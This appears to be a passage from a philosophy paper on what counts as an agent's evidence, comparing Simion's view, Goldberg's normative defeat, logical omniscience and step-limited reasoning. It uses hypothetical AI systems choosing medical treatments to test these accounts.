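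The accounts differ most on whether the fact in the weights is evidence. By stipulation, the model would give the figure if asked directly about the inherited condition. But it might not recall the figure when considering whether A is the cure, and then it would be in the same position as Ray. In that case, McCain's original definition excludes the figure, while under the versions that require only an ability, it may count as evidence. Under E=K, it counts only if what a model encodes can be knowledge, and experiments on recall in language models bear on that question.

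In the long calculation case, the system may have all the family's test results as evidence without having worked out what they imply. The table gives A wherever the data count as evidence, because the formula uses the probability that the data support. By the laws of inheritance, that probability is 0.99 whether or not anyone has calculated it. Someone who thinks this asks too much of a bounded agent should question the formula's probabilities, since the system already has the data.

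All four accounts exclude both the database's record and the other instance's, so a system that has to choose without them ought to give B. If the system has time to check and reason to suspect that either record exists, Kiesewetter's general constraint applies, and the system ought to query the database or ask the other instance before giving any drug.

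## The view that evidence includes what is in easy reach or should have been gathered

Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe*, uses seven similar cases to argue that people can fail to take in evidence that is nevertheless theirs. In one, a mathematics professor is prejudiced against his Black students. When he asks the class a question, his attention goes straight to the white students, and he doesn't notice that several Black students have raised their hands. On Williamson's E=K, the raised hands are not part of his evidence, because he doesn't know about them. What he does know may even support his belief that these students never take part.

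Simion counts all seven cases against E=K, but at least one seems compatible with it. In that case a detective, Dave, finds a butler's bloodstained gloves, his fingerprints on the murder weapon and his written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, who is a friend, did it. Dave knows these facts, so under E=K they are part of his evidence, and he is refusing to draw the conclusion they support. The professor's case is harder for E=K to explain, because his prejudice stops him from taking in the fact at all. If evidence is only what an agent already holds, people can reduce their evidence by not paying attention.

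Simion's remedy is to count facts within easy reach as evidence. Sanford Goldberg proposes instead that evidence an agent should have gathered can undermine its beliefs even though the agent never gathered it.

### Facts that an agent is in a position to know

Simion defines evidence as follows:

*Knowledge indicators: a fact e is evidence for an agent that p is true just when the agent is in a position to know e, and P(p | e) > P(p).*

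P is the probability on the agent's total body of evidence. Taken literally, this would exclude everything, because once *e* is part of the total, its probability is 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. The definition works if P leaves *e* out, so that it compares how likely *p* is with and without *e*.

A table in plain view is evidence that there is a table, and so is the fact that one seems to see a table. Counting appearances as evidence helps with Kelly's demon case, in which E=K may leave the deceived thinker with no evidence. On Simion's account, she has evidence as long as she is in a position to know that there *appears* to be blood on the knife. A wish for a table is not evidence of one, even if the person's wishes happen to correlate with the presence of tables without her realizing it.

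Simion also thinks people have a duty to believe what sufficient, undefeated evidence supports, and explains this duty by comparing belief with breathing. A heart can work properly even in a vat of orange juice, but lungs are malfunctioning if they take in no oxygen when there is plenty around. On this view, a mind that doesn't take in easily available evidence is malfunctioning in the same way.

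The view then depends on what is easily available, and Simion sets three limits on that. The qualitative limit concerns what a thinker can access and process. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult that its owner is home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son, who can't make the connection. The quantitative limit concerns how much a thinker can take in at one time. Someone looking at a crowded desk could notice any one of hundreds of facts, but not all of them together. Simion holds that this person's evidence is the largest set they can manage of the facts that are easiest to take in, such as those in the bright centre of their visual field. Williamson worried that too many facts may be equally easy to take in, as simple truths of arithmetic are. Simion replies that other norms then determine which range of facts the person ought to attend to. That seems a substantial concession,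 since it means that what people ought to attend to helps determine what their evidence is.

The environmental limit depends on a person's surroundings. People are supposed to read the newspaper on the table in front of them, but they don't have to read a letter under the doormat. They can't read everything, and in our society written testimony is more likely to be in a newspaper than under a doormat.

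Simion strictly distinguishes being in a position to know a fact from being in a position to *come to know* it. An agent that would first have to open its eyes, turn around, go into the next room or make a telephone call is only in a position to come to know the fact, so the fact is not evidence on Simion's definition. Simion leaves open whether such facts sometimes affect what the agent ought to believe.

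The newspaper example fits this distinction badly. A headline lying face up requires only a glance, but to read a report on page five, the person has to pick up the paper and turn the pages. If opening one's eyes is a further act, turning pages must be one too. It seems best to count the headline as part of the person's evidence and the report as something she should perhaps go on to read. On that reading, Simion's account adds less to the strict views than "easy reach" suggests. It mainly adds facts that are already before the agent's senses or mind but that the agent has failed to notice.

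### What kind of thinker an AI system is

The word "can" in these limits refers to what a kind of thinker can do, not what the individual can do. In one of Simion's cases, George asks the way to Glasgow's central station. Anna, an expert on the city, tells him it is to the right, but he doesn't believe her because he thinks women are untrustworthy. His prejudice may be so strong that he is unable to believe her. But people with his mental capacities can believe women, so he should believe her. In *Resistance to Evidence and Epistemic Proper Function* (2024), Simion states the general principle that limits of adult human cognitive architecture restrict what a person ought to believe, while an individual's own failings do not.

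Simion's account applies to an AI system only if some of the system's processes have the function of generating knowledge. Being an artefact does not rule this out, since Simion holds that functions generate norms for can openers as well as for hearts. Roughly, a process has a function if it produced a beneficial effect in the past and that benefit helps explain why the process still exists. Developers keep and build on models that give people true and useful answers, so some of a model's processes may well have the function of generating knowledge. Others may not, because training a model to predict text also rewards it for reproducing common mistakes.

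It is harder to say how broad the kind should be. The same system can be classed as a language model, a model of a certain size, one particular model, and perhaps a model with a search engine. Simion's example of her son shows that a kind can be narrower than a species, and a small model might differ from a large one as a child differs from an adult. But if the kind can be as narrow as one particular model, blind spots included, that model could never count as overlooking evidence. For humans, Simion can define the kind by the architecture that adults share and treat prejudice as a departure from it. This is harder for a language model, because its architecture can do almost nothing before training, and its abilities and blind spots both come from the weights. One reasonable standard is what models of similar size and training can generally do, although nothing in the theory singles it out.

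By that standard, the test result in the referral letter is evidence for the system in the drug case even if this model tends to skip such lines, as long as comparable models pick them up. The figure in the weights is evidence if comparable models would easily produce it when considering the patient, but Simion excludes mental states that are buried too deep to reach. The system is in a position to know the family's test results, but if models of its kind can't easily work out what the results imply, they may not be evidence that A is the cure, just as the car is not evidence for the child. Querying a database is much like making a telephone call, so the system is only in a position to come to know what the record contains. The same is true of what the other instance has read.

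### Evidence that a role requires

Goldberg starts from what people expect of one another. Patients expect their doctor to keep up with medical research, and they are entitled to. A review of his 2018 book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* gives the example of general practitioners whose practice is to read every issue of the *British Medical Journal* promptly. Suppose a doctor still believes stress causes stomach ulcers because she has not read the research showing that bacteria do. Her belief may fit everything she has learned, but on Goldberg's view it is not justified, because the reading that others were entitled to expect of her would have undermined it.

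This is normative defeat, the supposed loss of justification caused by evidence an agent lacks but should have had. Matheson, in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, quotes Goldberg's definition, which comes to this:

*Normative defeat: an agent's justification for believing p is defeated if its evidence supports p, others are entitled to expect something of it that bears on this belief, it would have had further evidence if it had met the expectation, it lacks that evidence, and p is not justified on the old and the further evidence together.*

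The expectation can also come from an arrangement at home. In one of Goldberg's examples, Jackie and her wife keep a list on the refrigerator of what they have run out of, and each expects the other to read it before shopping. When Jackie last looked, three days ago, the list had only apples on it. Her wife has since added milk, but Jackie goes to the shop without checking again and believes that apples are all they need. Goldberg thinks her wife can fairly criticize Jackie's belief as well as her failure to look.

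Evidence can be within an agent's reach even if no one is entitled to expect the agent to have it. Graf illustrates this in *The No-Defeater Clause* with an unopened letter about where a friend is. If the letter is on your desk, you may be required to have read it. If it is on a colleague's desk, you could get it but aren't required to. If it is still at the post office, you can't get it.

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg holds that a belief can be no more justified than it is on the agent's total evidence, and no more justified than it would have been if the agent had also had all the evidence it should have had. Goldberg calls this view "Epistemic Strict Liability" because it applies regardless of what the agent had reason to expect. If a trusted colleague assures the doctor that the new journals only confirm what she thinks, the unread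 research still undermines her belief.

### Three claims about an unread finding

Three claims about the doctor are easy to confuse: that the research is part of her evidence, that it undermines her belief, and that she should have read it. They have different consequences for what she ought to do. Suppose she is treating an ulcer, and either stress or bacteria must have caused it. Her own evidence gives stress a probability of 0.9 and bacteria 0.1, and the research she hasn't read would reverse these figures.

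| Treatment | Value if bacteria are the cause | Value if stress is the cause | Expected value on her own evidence | Expected value with the research added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 100 | −10 | 1 | 89 |
| Rest and antacids | 40 | 60 | 58 | 42 |

If the research is part of her evidence, she ought to prescribe antibiotics, although everything she has read makes this look like a far worse choice. This verdict faces Kiesewetter's objection that an agent who must act at once can't respond to a fact she hasn't learned. If the research is not part of her evidence but she should have read it, then she did wrong by neglecting her journals in the preceding months, but if she has no time to read anything today, she ought to prescribe rest and antacids.

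Goldberg's own claim, that the research undermines her belief, doesn't tell her which treatment to choose. If we treat the two ceilings as limits on probability, her justification for "stress is the cause" can be at most 0.1, the figure with the research added. Her justification for "bacteria are the cause" can also be at most 0.1, the figure on her own evidence. These add up to at most 0.2, but exactly one of the claims is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The ceilings therefore can't supply the probabilities needed to calculate expected value. Goldberg can reply that justification is not a kind of probability, but the calculation would still need probabilities from somewhere else.

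Matheson raises a similar difficulty by asking what Jackie should believe if she may not believe that apples are all they need. Suspending judgment seems wrong, since she has good reason to believe it and none to doubt it, and disbelieving it would be worse. The difficulty arises because, on Goldberg's account, missing evidence can only count against a belief. A note confirming that they needed only apples would have given Jackie no extra support. Goldberg could let missing evidence count for a belief as well as against it, but that would come close to saying that the note was part of her evidence.

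An agent's failure to look for evidence does not always undermine its belief. In Matheson's example, two economists, Pat and Kat, each have the job of finding out whether a tax plan will add to the deficit. Kat researches the question for a month while Pat watches the World Cup. Pat then overhears Kat, whom she knows to be an expert, say that it will. Pat now knows the answer, even though she neglected her job.

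### Harman's newspaper

The idea that missing evidence matters draws heavily on examples from Harman (1973). In one, a political leader is assassinated, and his associates, who fear a coup, announce on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. A reporter had already telephoned the true story to his newspaper, which prints it. A woman reads the report and believes it, unaware of the announcement everyone else has heard. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but Harman thinks she doesn't know that the leader is dead, since it is implausible that she could know simply because she lacks evidence everyone else has.

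Harman then changes the case so that a saboteur cuts the wire to the transmitter and only the conspirators in the studio hear the announcement. Now the woman does know, although learning of the announcement would still have destroyed her justification. So evidence that someone lacks does not destroy knowledge merely by existing. Harman admits he has no general rule for when it does.

Defenders of normative defeat have appealed to these cases, but Harman took the woman's belief to be justified even though it isn't knowledge. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that this position is not viable. On this argument, either the unheard announcement has no bearing on whether she knows, and one has to explain why so many people judge that she doesn't, or it deprives her of knowledge by defeating her justification.

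This choice affects what she ought to do less than one might expect. Suppose she is a diplomat who must decide whether to evacuate her staff before a coup. If she doesn't know that the leader is dead, E=K excludes that fact from her evidence, but she still knows that a newspaper reported it, and the report makes it very likely. She ought to evacuate them either way. She might have to keep them there only if the false announcement were itself part of her evidence, which would be a strange result, because the facts and everything she has read favour evacuating.

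### Careless inquiry and justified belief

Conee and Feldman anticipated cases like Jackie's in their original statement of evidentialism. They wrote that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions", because on their view it doesn't matter how a person got her evidence. Feldman later added that whether to look for more evidence is a practical or moral matter, because it depends on one's options and on what one cares about.

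Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist named Pete challenges this answer. Pete presents a pet hypothesis at a conference and pays so little attention to his critics that he never hears a devastating objection. Graf points out that this inattention makes Pete's way of forming beliefs less reliable and distorts the evidence he ends up with, so it is more than a professional failing. In *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021), Goldberg adds that explaining such cases away has more serious drawbacks than many realize, because people have expectations of this kind about one another all the time.

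*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Simion 2024) also rejects the idea that the fault is only moral. In its example, Mary's husband stays late at the office, comes home smelling of floral perfume and keeps having coffee with a colleague, and Mary is glad that he is making friends. Her trust may be morally admirable, since people owe their families more trust than they owe strangers, but her belief that he is faithful is still unjustified. This is a good reply for Simion's own account but does little for Goldberg's, because Mary already has the evidence, having seen the signs and smelled the perfume.

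Simion uses this difference to object to Goldberg's view, varying the case of Dave, the detective who found proof that the butler was guilty and wouldn't believe it. Dave's lazy colleague Greg glances around the same crime scene, finds nothing and concludes there is nothing to find. Both men fall short of what people expect of detectives, so a theory based on expectations treats them alike. But only Dave is resisting evidence he has, whereas Greg should have looked harder.

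An evidentialist might argue that people like Jackie do have evidence against their beliefs. Jackie knows that the list often changes within three days, which is a reason to doubt that apples are all they need. Matheson accepts this but doesn't think it covers every case. Minh, a lawyer, studied the law relevant to a lawsuit a year ago. He knows that this part of the law seldom changes, and a trusted colleague has assured him that it hasn't. The law has changed, and his clients were entitled to expect him to check for himself, but nothing in his evidence counts seriously against his belief that it is the same.

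Matheson proposes a second standard, robust justification, which requires both that a belief fit the agent's evidence and that the agent gathered that evidence responsibly. Minh's belief is justified but not robustly justified. Pat's belief isn't robustly justified either, although Pat has knowledge. This looks like the best account of such cases because it explains what is wrong with the belief without counting the missing evidence as the agent's own or changing the agent's probabilities.

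### Unstable expectations and bad ones

Normative defeat also makes justification depend on events the agent knows nothing about. In Matheson's example, Lenny, a lawyer, believes his clients are liable, but he has neglected the reading that would have shown him they aren't. The clients leave a message dismissing him, then leave another withdrawing the dismissal before he has heard either. On Goldberg's definition, his belief is unjustified before the first call, justified between the calls, and unjustified again after the second. Goldberg could make defeat depend on the expectations in force when Lenny should have done the reading. But that wouldn't help with Edith, an editor who hasn't checked a manuscript but reports that it contains errors because every manuscript she has seen did. This one is flawless. Her employer is entitled to expect her to check, so normative defeat makes her belief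 unjustified even when she mentions it at home to a neighbour who doesn't expect her to check.

Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, raises a problem about timing. If unread evidence against a belief has already lowered an agent's justification to what it would be after reading, reading the evidence makes no difference to that justification. But reading it surely ought to lower the agent's confidence. Benton considers the reply that justification falls partly before the agent reads the evidence and partly after, and notes that Goldberg's ceilings don't determine how far it falls at each stage.

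Benton also doubts that normative defeat can help to explain knowledge. Suppose that you are in a pub with Blake when a friend texts you that Blake is at the park. You haven't read the message, though there may be a clear sense in which you should have. The message doesn't threaten your belief that Blake is in the pub, because you know that he is with you. If you had only a note from Blake saying that he was heading to the pub, the message might well threaten that belief. So whether missing evidence defeats a belief seems to depend on whether the agent knows, but defeat was supposed to explain why agents sometimes fail to know. Goldberg's later definition suggests a reply, because it requires that the belief be unjustified on the old and the missing evidence together, and seeing Blake across the table outweighs a text message. This explanation doesn't rely on the notion of knowledge, so the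 objection seems weaker than the one about timing.

Simion's main objection is that social expectations can themselves be bad. If they are the source of the norms of belief, then members of a community that customarily distrusts people who report sexual assaults can ignore these reports without any fault in their beliefs. On this view, a community could also weaken the victims' testimony just by becoming more sexist.

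According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg counts an expectation tied to a role only if the practice behind it has widely acknowledged standards, has not been seriously challenged, and tends to make people's beliefs more reliable. A practice of ignoring truthful reports fails the last test. Simion replies that reliability applies only to the beliefs people hold, not to those they fail to form. But people who ignore the reports also end up with false beliefs about who is innocent, so the reliability test seems to deal with harmful practices. It helps less with a community that has no practice of sharing information about assaults, where nobody has an expectation that could be violated.

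The reviewer objects that Goldberg can't use reliability to test which expectations are legitimate, because he wants to explain why people ought to form reliable beliefs by appealing to what others may expect of them. This objection matters for his theory of where the norms of belief come from, but it matters less for deciding whether a doctor should have read her journals, since an independent standard of good inquiry can settle that.

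Expectations also change with technology. The reviewer remarks that people once expected others to know their way around the places where they lived, and now everyone just uses a phone. When looking something up becomes easy, people may stop expecting an agent to remember it and start expecting it to check. A hospital could make this change in a day by requiring its AI system to query the database before every prescription. If the system then skipped the query, it would break a legitimate rule, and its beliefs about the patient would not be robustly justified. But the test result in the database would still not be part of the system's evidence.

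## The view that evidence includes everything that follows from it

An agent can hold all the facts it needs without seeing what they imply. In the AI drug case, for example, the system may not have worked out that the family's enzyme tests make drug A 99 percent likely to be the cure. Any account that counts the tests as evidence still implies that it ought to give A, because standard probability theory treats whatever follows from a body of evidence as already settled:

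*Logically complete evidence: if an agent's body of evidence entails a claim, the evidential probability of that claim is 1, whether or not the agent has worked it out.*

A claim that follows from the evidence need not be part of it. On E=K, for example, an agent's evidence includes only what it knows, and it may not know everything that its knowledge implies. But the claim still has probability 1, so it affects the expected value of every act as it would if it were part of the evidence.

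### Why probability theory implies logical omniscience

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, gives the standard axioms for any claims p and q:

1. P(p) ≥ 0.
2. If p is a necessary truth, P(p) = 1.
3. If p and q cannot both be true, P(p ∨ q) = P(p) + P(q).

Here ∨ means "or", and ¬ below means "not". Axiom 2 directly gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A short proof shows that a claim is also at least as probable as anything that entails it. Since q ∨ ¬q is a logical truth and its two halves exclude each other, P(¬q) = 1 − P(q). No probability can be negative, so none can exceed 1 either. Now suppose that p entails q. Then p and ¬q cannot both be true, so

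P(p ∨ ¬q) = P(p) + 1 − P(q).

This total is at most 1, so P(p) ≤ P(q).

Under the probability axioms, logically equivalent claims have the same probability, since each entails the other. And if evidence *e* entails a hypothesis *h*, then *e* is equivalent to *h* ∧ *e* ("h and e"), so P(h | e) = P(h ∧ e) / P(e) = 1, provided that P(e) is above 0. An agent whose credences obeyed these axioms would be logically omniscient.

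How much this view demands depends on what counts as a necessary truth. Smithies notes that if everything that could not have been otherwise counted, a rational agent would have to be certain that water is H₂O before anyone had done any chemistry. Counting only logical truths, on the other hand, might leave out arithmetic. David Chalmers proposes a middle option, which counts whatever ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without observation. The choice makes little difference to calculations with particular numbers, because their results follow logically from a few basic rules of arithmetic.

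Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, saw the difficulty. Hacking quotes his remark that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

### A safe that opens to prime factors

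The difficulty is worse when a life depends on the calculation. Suppose a patient has swallowed poison and the only antidote is in a safe. The safe opens if someone enters the two prime factors of a 600-digit number printed on its door. (The prime factors of 11,413, for example, are 101 and 113.) An AI system controls the keypad and has one attempt, but no computer available to it could find the factors before the patient dies. The system can instead order an ordinary treatment, which leaves some lasting damage. If it tries the safe first and fails, it will be too late for the treatment to work. As in the drug case, a full recovery is worth 100, a partial one 80 and death −1000.

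The factors follow from the number, so the evidential probability that they will open the safe is 1, and entering them has an expected value of 100. So the system ought, in the evidence-relative sense, to enter them. But it has no way to tell which numbers they are. The smaller factor could be any of more than 10²⁹⁷ primes, so a guess would almost certainly kill the patient.

Compare a second safe, which opens to two equally long numbers that its manufacturer drew at random and told nobody.

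| Act | Expected value if the code is the prime factors of the printed number | Expected value if the code is random and secret |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the numbers that are in fact the code | 100 | almost −1000 |
| Enter any other numbers | −1000 | almost −1000 |
| Order the ordinary treatment | 80 | 80 |

The system cannot work out either code in time. Yet if its evidence includes everything that follows from it, the system ought to enter the first safe's code, and to order the ordinary treatment when faced with the second.

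This threatens the purpose of the evidence-relative ought, which was to excuse agents for what they could not know. Fred Feldman, in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, describes how some utilitarians adopted expected utility after critics objected that people often can't determine which act would actually be best. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an online article on utilitarianism, also calls expected value the natural response to such worries. But if evidence includes everything that follows from it, expected value helps only with ignorance of empirical facts, so it excuses the doctor whose patient has an undetectable allergy but not the system that cannot factor the number in time.

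Jackson's problem also returns. The system knows that some pair of primes opens the safe and that the printed number determines which pair, so it can work out that it ought not to order the ordinary treatment. If it never did what it believed to be wrong, it would have to guess, and Zimmerman rejected the Objective View because that view put Jill in the same position.

### Whether an agent can do what it cannot identify

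A natural reply is that the system can't open the safe, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. This reply depends on the sense of "can". In *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Thomason (2016) points out that a program that picks two primes at random "can" factor a number in one step, since it might pick the right ones. In the ordinary sense, though, people can't log into an email account without knowing the password.

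Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses this kind of inability to argue against the theory that one ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she is able to make every move in some sequence that would defeat him. She argues that people likewise can't produce the best consequences open to them, so it is false that they ought to. On her account, someone can do something only if trying would make success significantly more likely. The system fails this test because trying to open the safe would give it almost no chance of success. Howard-Snyder allows that the difficulty may spread to subjective consequentialism, which uses probabilities relative to what the agent knows, believes or could find out, and the safe example shows one way it can.

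Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, questions the claim that people cannot produce the best consequences, and compares the task to opening a safe whose ten-digit combination you don't know. You can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and dialing those would open the safe. You would succeed if you tried to dial those digits but fail if you tried to open the safe, so whether you can perform the act may depend on how you describe it. Carlson also argues that objective consequentialism requires the particular act that has the best consequences, but does not require it under the description "producing the best consequences".

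Andrić (2016) agrees with Howard-Snyder that she cannot beat Karpov, and borrows an example from Eric Wiland: you can't write an article that explains how to cure AIDS, although you could press the keys that would produce one. Andrić still defends objective consequentialism, arguing that its general principle explains what makes acts obligatory and is not an instruction people have to follow. The chess player is obliged only to make certain moves, which she can do. Howard-Snyder had objected that such a theory would be a huge list of unrelated duties, but on Andrić's reading the principle explains what they have in common. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, Qizilbash (1999) says the theory's chief defence is to restrict it to acts people can perform, but argues that "ought implies can" still discredits it. Howard-Snyder tried to rebut both critics in *Response to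 Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999).

Andrić's defence seems to work for the safe too. The system can type the two factors, so an obligation to type them does not violate "ought implies can". But the defence does little for anyone who accepts the evidence-relative ought because of Jackson's case. Jill can also give John drug A, but only by gambling with his life. Anyone who thinks this excuses Jill should also excuse the system, which could enter the factors only by gambling at far worse odds.

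### What an ideal of perfect logic is for

Defenders of logical omniscience usually present it as an ideal of rational belief. Richard Foley objected that perfect knowledge of the empirical facts would then be just as good an ideal. Smithies replies with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is near her and that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry knows the general rule but doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Neither of them concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. An agent that corrected every mistake like Kelly's would know all of logic, but it still wouldn't know empirical facts like the one Cherry is missing.

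This is a good argument for counting at least some consequences as evidence. The adult who missed the point of the warning on the poisoned candy made Kelly's mistake. If unnoticed consequences never counted, we would have to excuse that mistake under the evidence-relative ought.

Nobody can meet the ideal, but Smithies denies that rationality requires only what people can do. A man with Capgras delusion may be unable to stop believing that an impostor has replaced his wife, but he is still irrational. Smithies suggests that "ought" has a thin sense, in which people ought to meet an ideal regardless of their abilities, and a thick sense, in which they ought to do only what others could fairly hold them responsible for doing.

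Another of Christensen's examples shows how the two senses differ. Someone has proved a complicated theorem and checked the proof several times. By ideal standards, she should bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct, but by ordinary standards this would be foolish, because she knows she makes mistakes. Smithies holds that ordinary standards rank the options in the same order as ideal standards, but exclude any that the person can't take on the basis of good enough reasoning. Similarly, a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat should ideally shake his opponent's hand, but if he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet, he should leave the court at once.

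By this test, the system at the safe ought, in the thick sense, to order the ordinary treatment. That is the sensible verdict, and Smithies can accept it. But the verdict depends on what the system can work out, which is not part of the ideal.

Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, explains how an ideal verdict and an ordinary one can both be true without treating "ought" as ambiguous. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements rely on the same ranking of outcomes, but the second treats her distance from the library as fixed. In Carr's view, ordinary norms treat some of an agent's cognitive limitations as fixed, and ideal norms treat none of them as fixed.

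Carr thinks the ideal is worth studying because ordinary norms depend on convention and context. People usually excuse limited memory and slow thinking but not racial bias or overconfidence about one's driving, and Carr finds no sharp, principled line between the two. Ordinary norms even forbid some perfectly reliable reasoning. In one example, a thinker infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr suggests that communities benefit from agreeing on a small set of rules because their members can then trust one another's conclusions, but that other sets would have worked equally well.

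This is a good reason for theorists to study the ideal, and Carr thinks a complete account of ordinary rationality needs it too. But that doesn't mean the ideal should determine what an agent ought to do. At 5:40, Kerry can no longer return the books by six, so useful advice is about what to do tomorrow. The system at the safe similarly needs advice that takes its limits into account.

### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

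Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an ideal reasoner is not always right to be certain about logic. In an example adapted from Christensen, Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes an impeccable proof of a logical truth, L. She then learns that someone had slipped her an imperceptible drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she worked. If she remains certain of L, she seems dogmatic, because she is assuming that this news is misleading without any independent reason to think she is immune to the drug.

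In Christensen's version, the drug makes 99 percent of people prone to errors in reasoning and leaves the rest unaffected. If half the claims that impaired logicians "prove" are false, a reasonable credence in L would be 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.5. Standard probability theory rules this out. Since L is a logical truth, P(L | D) = 1 for any evidence D with a probability above 0, including the news about the drug.

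Skipper argues that Dr. Smart should be modest even if she never makes a mistake in logic. Her reliability is an empirical matter, so even a perfect reasoner could have strong but misleading evidence that she is unreliable. If ideal rationality requires her to respect that evidence, it cannot also require her to be certain of L.

Smithies had already answered Christensen's argument by distinguishing having justification for a belief from holding the belief in a justified way. On this account, logical truths themselves give everyone conclusive justification for believing them, and news of a drug cannot remove that justification. The news can stop ordinary thinkers from using it, because they would feel just as certain if their proof were wrong. An ideal reasoner's beliefs track the logical facts perfectly, so she can stay certain of L while doubting the quality of her own reasoning.

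One of Skipper's two objections is that agents who have justification for a belief should be able, at least in principle, to hold it in a justified way. A baseball fan who has good evidence that his team will win, but believes it out of wishful thinking, could have relied on the evidence instead. An ordinary logician who learns of the drug cannot do the same, because the news prevents it. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because Smithies can reply that the news has this effect only on fallible thinkers.

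The other objection is harder to answer. On Smithies's account, Dr. Smart should think that her proof is probably flawed but that its conclusion is certainly true, so she must consider herself lucky. If this happened with twenty proofs, and flawed proofs led to true conclusions half the time, she would have to believe that a roughly one-in-a-million coincidence had occurred. She could infer instead that she is immune to the drug, but then she would be relying on the conclusions that the drug gives her reason to doubt. Skipper acknowledges that some philosophers think it can be rational to regard oneself as lucky to be rational.

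Christensen responds that the ideals of respecting logic, following the evidence and keeping one's beliefs in line with how reliable one thinks one is can conflict, so Dr. Smart falls short of some ideal whatever she does. Skipper objects that this doesn't tell her which ideal to sacrifice, even though it seems clear that she should lower her confidence in L.

The same problem can arise in the AI drug case. Suppose the system finishes its long calculation and correctly arrives at 0.99. It also has good evidence that one in ten of its calculations of this length goes wrong, and that drugs A and C are equally likely to be the cure when this happens. A sensible estimate of the probability that A is the cure is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.941. This is below the threshold of about 0.982, so the system should give drug B. But if evidence is logically complete, the system's error rate makes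 no difference. The family's tests support 0.99 however badly the system calculates, so it ought to give A.

### Evidential support without obligation

One could keep logical completeness as an account of what evidence supports but deny that it determines what an agent ought to do. The number on the safe would then conclusively support the claim that these two primes are its factors, but the system would still be right to order the ordinary treatment. Smithies's distinction between thin and thick senses of "ought" suggests this view. Skipper mentions, without endorsing, the related view that logic and evidence impose different kinds of norms and that no overall verdict combines them.

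A drawback of this compromise is that the evidence-relative ought would depend partly on an agent's ability, as well as on its evidence, its options and their values. If two systems had the same family's test results but only one was fast enough to finish the calculation, the faster system ought to give drug A and the slower one ought to give drug B.

The expected value formula would also need different probabilities, which would violate the standard axioms if they left the factors of a known number uncertain. An act's expected value might then depend on how one describes it. Described as "entering the prime factors", the act is certain to open the safe and so has a value of 100, but described as entering the two specific numbers, it has a value of almost −1000 by the system's own estimate. One could count only descriptions under which trying would make success likely, as Howard-Snyder's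 account of ability suggests, but that is an addition to the theory. Some formal models of limited reasoning, such as the one Estrup (2025) outlines in *The problem of logical omniscience*, assign costs to an agent's inferences, though Thomason judged in 2016 that no adequate solution existed.

The last problem, which Carr identifies, is deciding which failures of reasoning excuse an agent. If they all do, the adult with the poisoned candy has done nothing wrong, and the evidence-relative ought hardly differs from the belief-relative one. If none do, the system ought to enter the factors. The compromise still seems better than either extreme, even if the boundary it needs is partly a matter of convention.

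## The view that evidence is what the agent can compute in time

Counting only the conclusions an agent has already drawn excuses careless reasoning, and counting everything that follows from its evidence demands the impossible. An intermediate view makes evidence depend on computing power:

*Time-limited evidence: an agent's evidence settles a claim just when the agent can work out the claim from that evidence before it has to act.*

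A language model usually works things out by thinking, so an operator who caps its thinking also limits what it can deduce. Thinking can also help a model recall a stored fact, but here we treat it as deduction. The definition leaves open what makes an agent *able* to work something out, and philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have given quite different answers.

### Counting the steps

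In 1967, Hacking proposed a very modest requirement, that an agent's credences be coherent only with respect to the inferences she has made. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, explain that he replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A claim is personally possible for an agent if she doesn't know that it is false. Someone who hasn't noticed that 391 is 17 times 23 can therefore give some credence to the claim that 391 is prime.

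Hacking deliberately requires no inference, however easy, because he thought that requiring any would lead back towards omniscience. The adult who read the warning on the poisoned candy and drew no conclusion would then meet the requirement. Hacking answers this worry using the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money overall. A bookmaker who knew all of logic could sell one to anybody, but people are at fault if a bookmaker who knows no more than they do can sell them one. Ellery Eells objected that if an agent hasn't noticed an inconsistency in her credences, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does won't have noticed it either. She would then count as rational as long as she was unaware of her mistakes.

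A natural repair is to require the obvious inferences and no others. Skipper and Bjerring show why this fails. One can break any long proof into steps that are each obvious. If an agent must accept whatever follows obviously from what it accepts, it must accept the first step, then the second, and so on to the end. A rule that was supposed to cover only obvious inferences ends up covering all of them. Their own solution is to count the steps:

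*n-step entailment: a set of claims n-entails a further claim if at most n applications of the agent's rules of inference lead from the set to that claim.*

Suppose that n is 20. The agent can reach a claim 15 steps away, but it can reach another claim 15 steps beyond that only after reaching the first. The view therefore doesn't imply that the agent is logically omniscient. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if A n-entails B and an agent's credence in A is x, then some chain of reasoning of at most n steps would bring its credence in B to at least x, though the agent need not have that credence yet.

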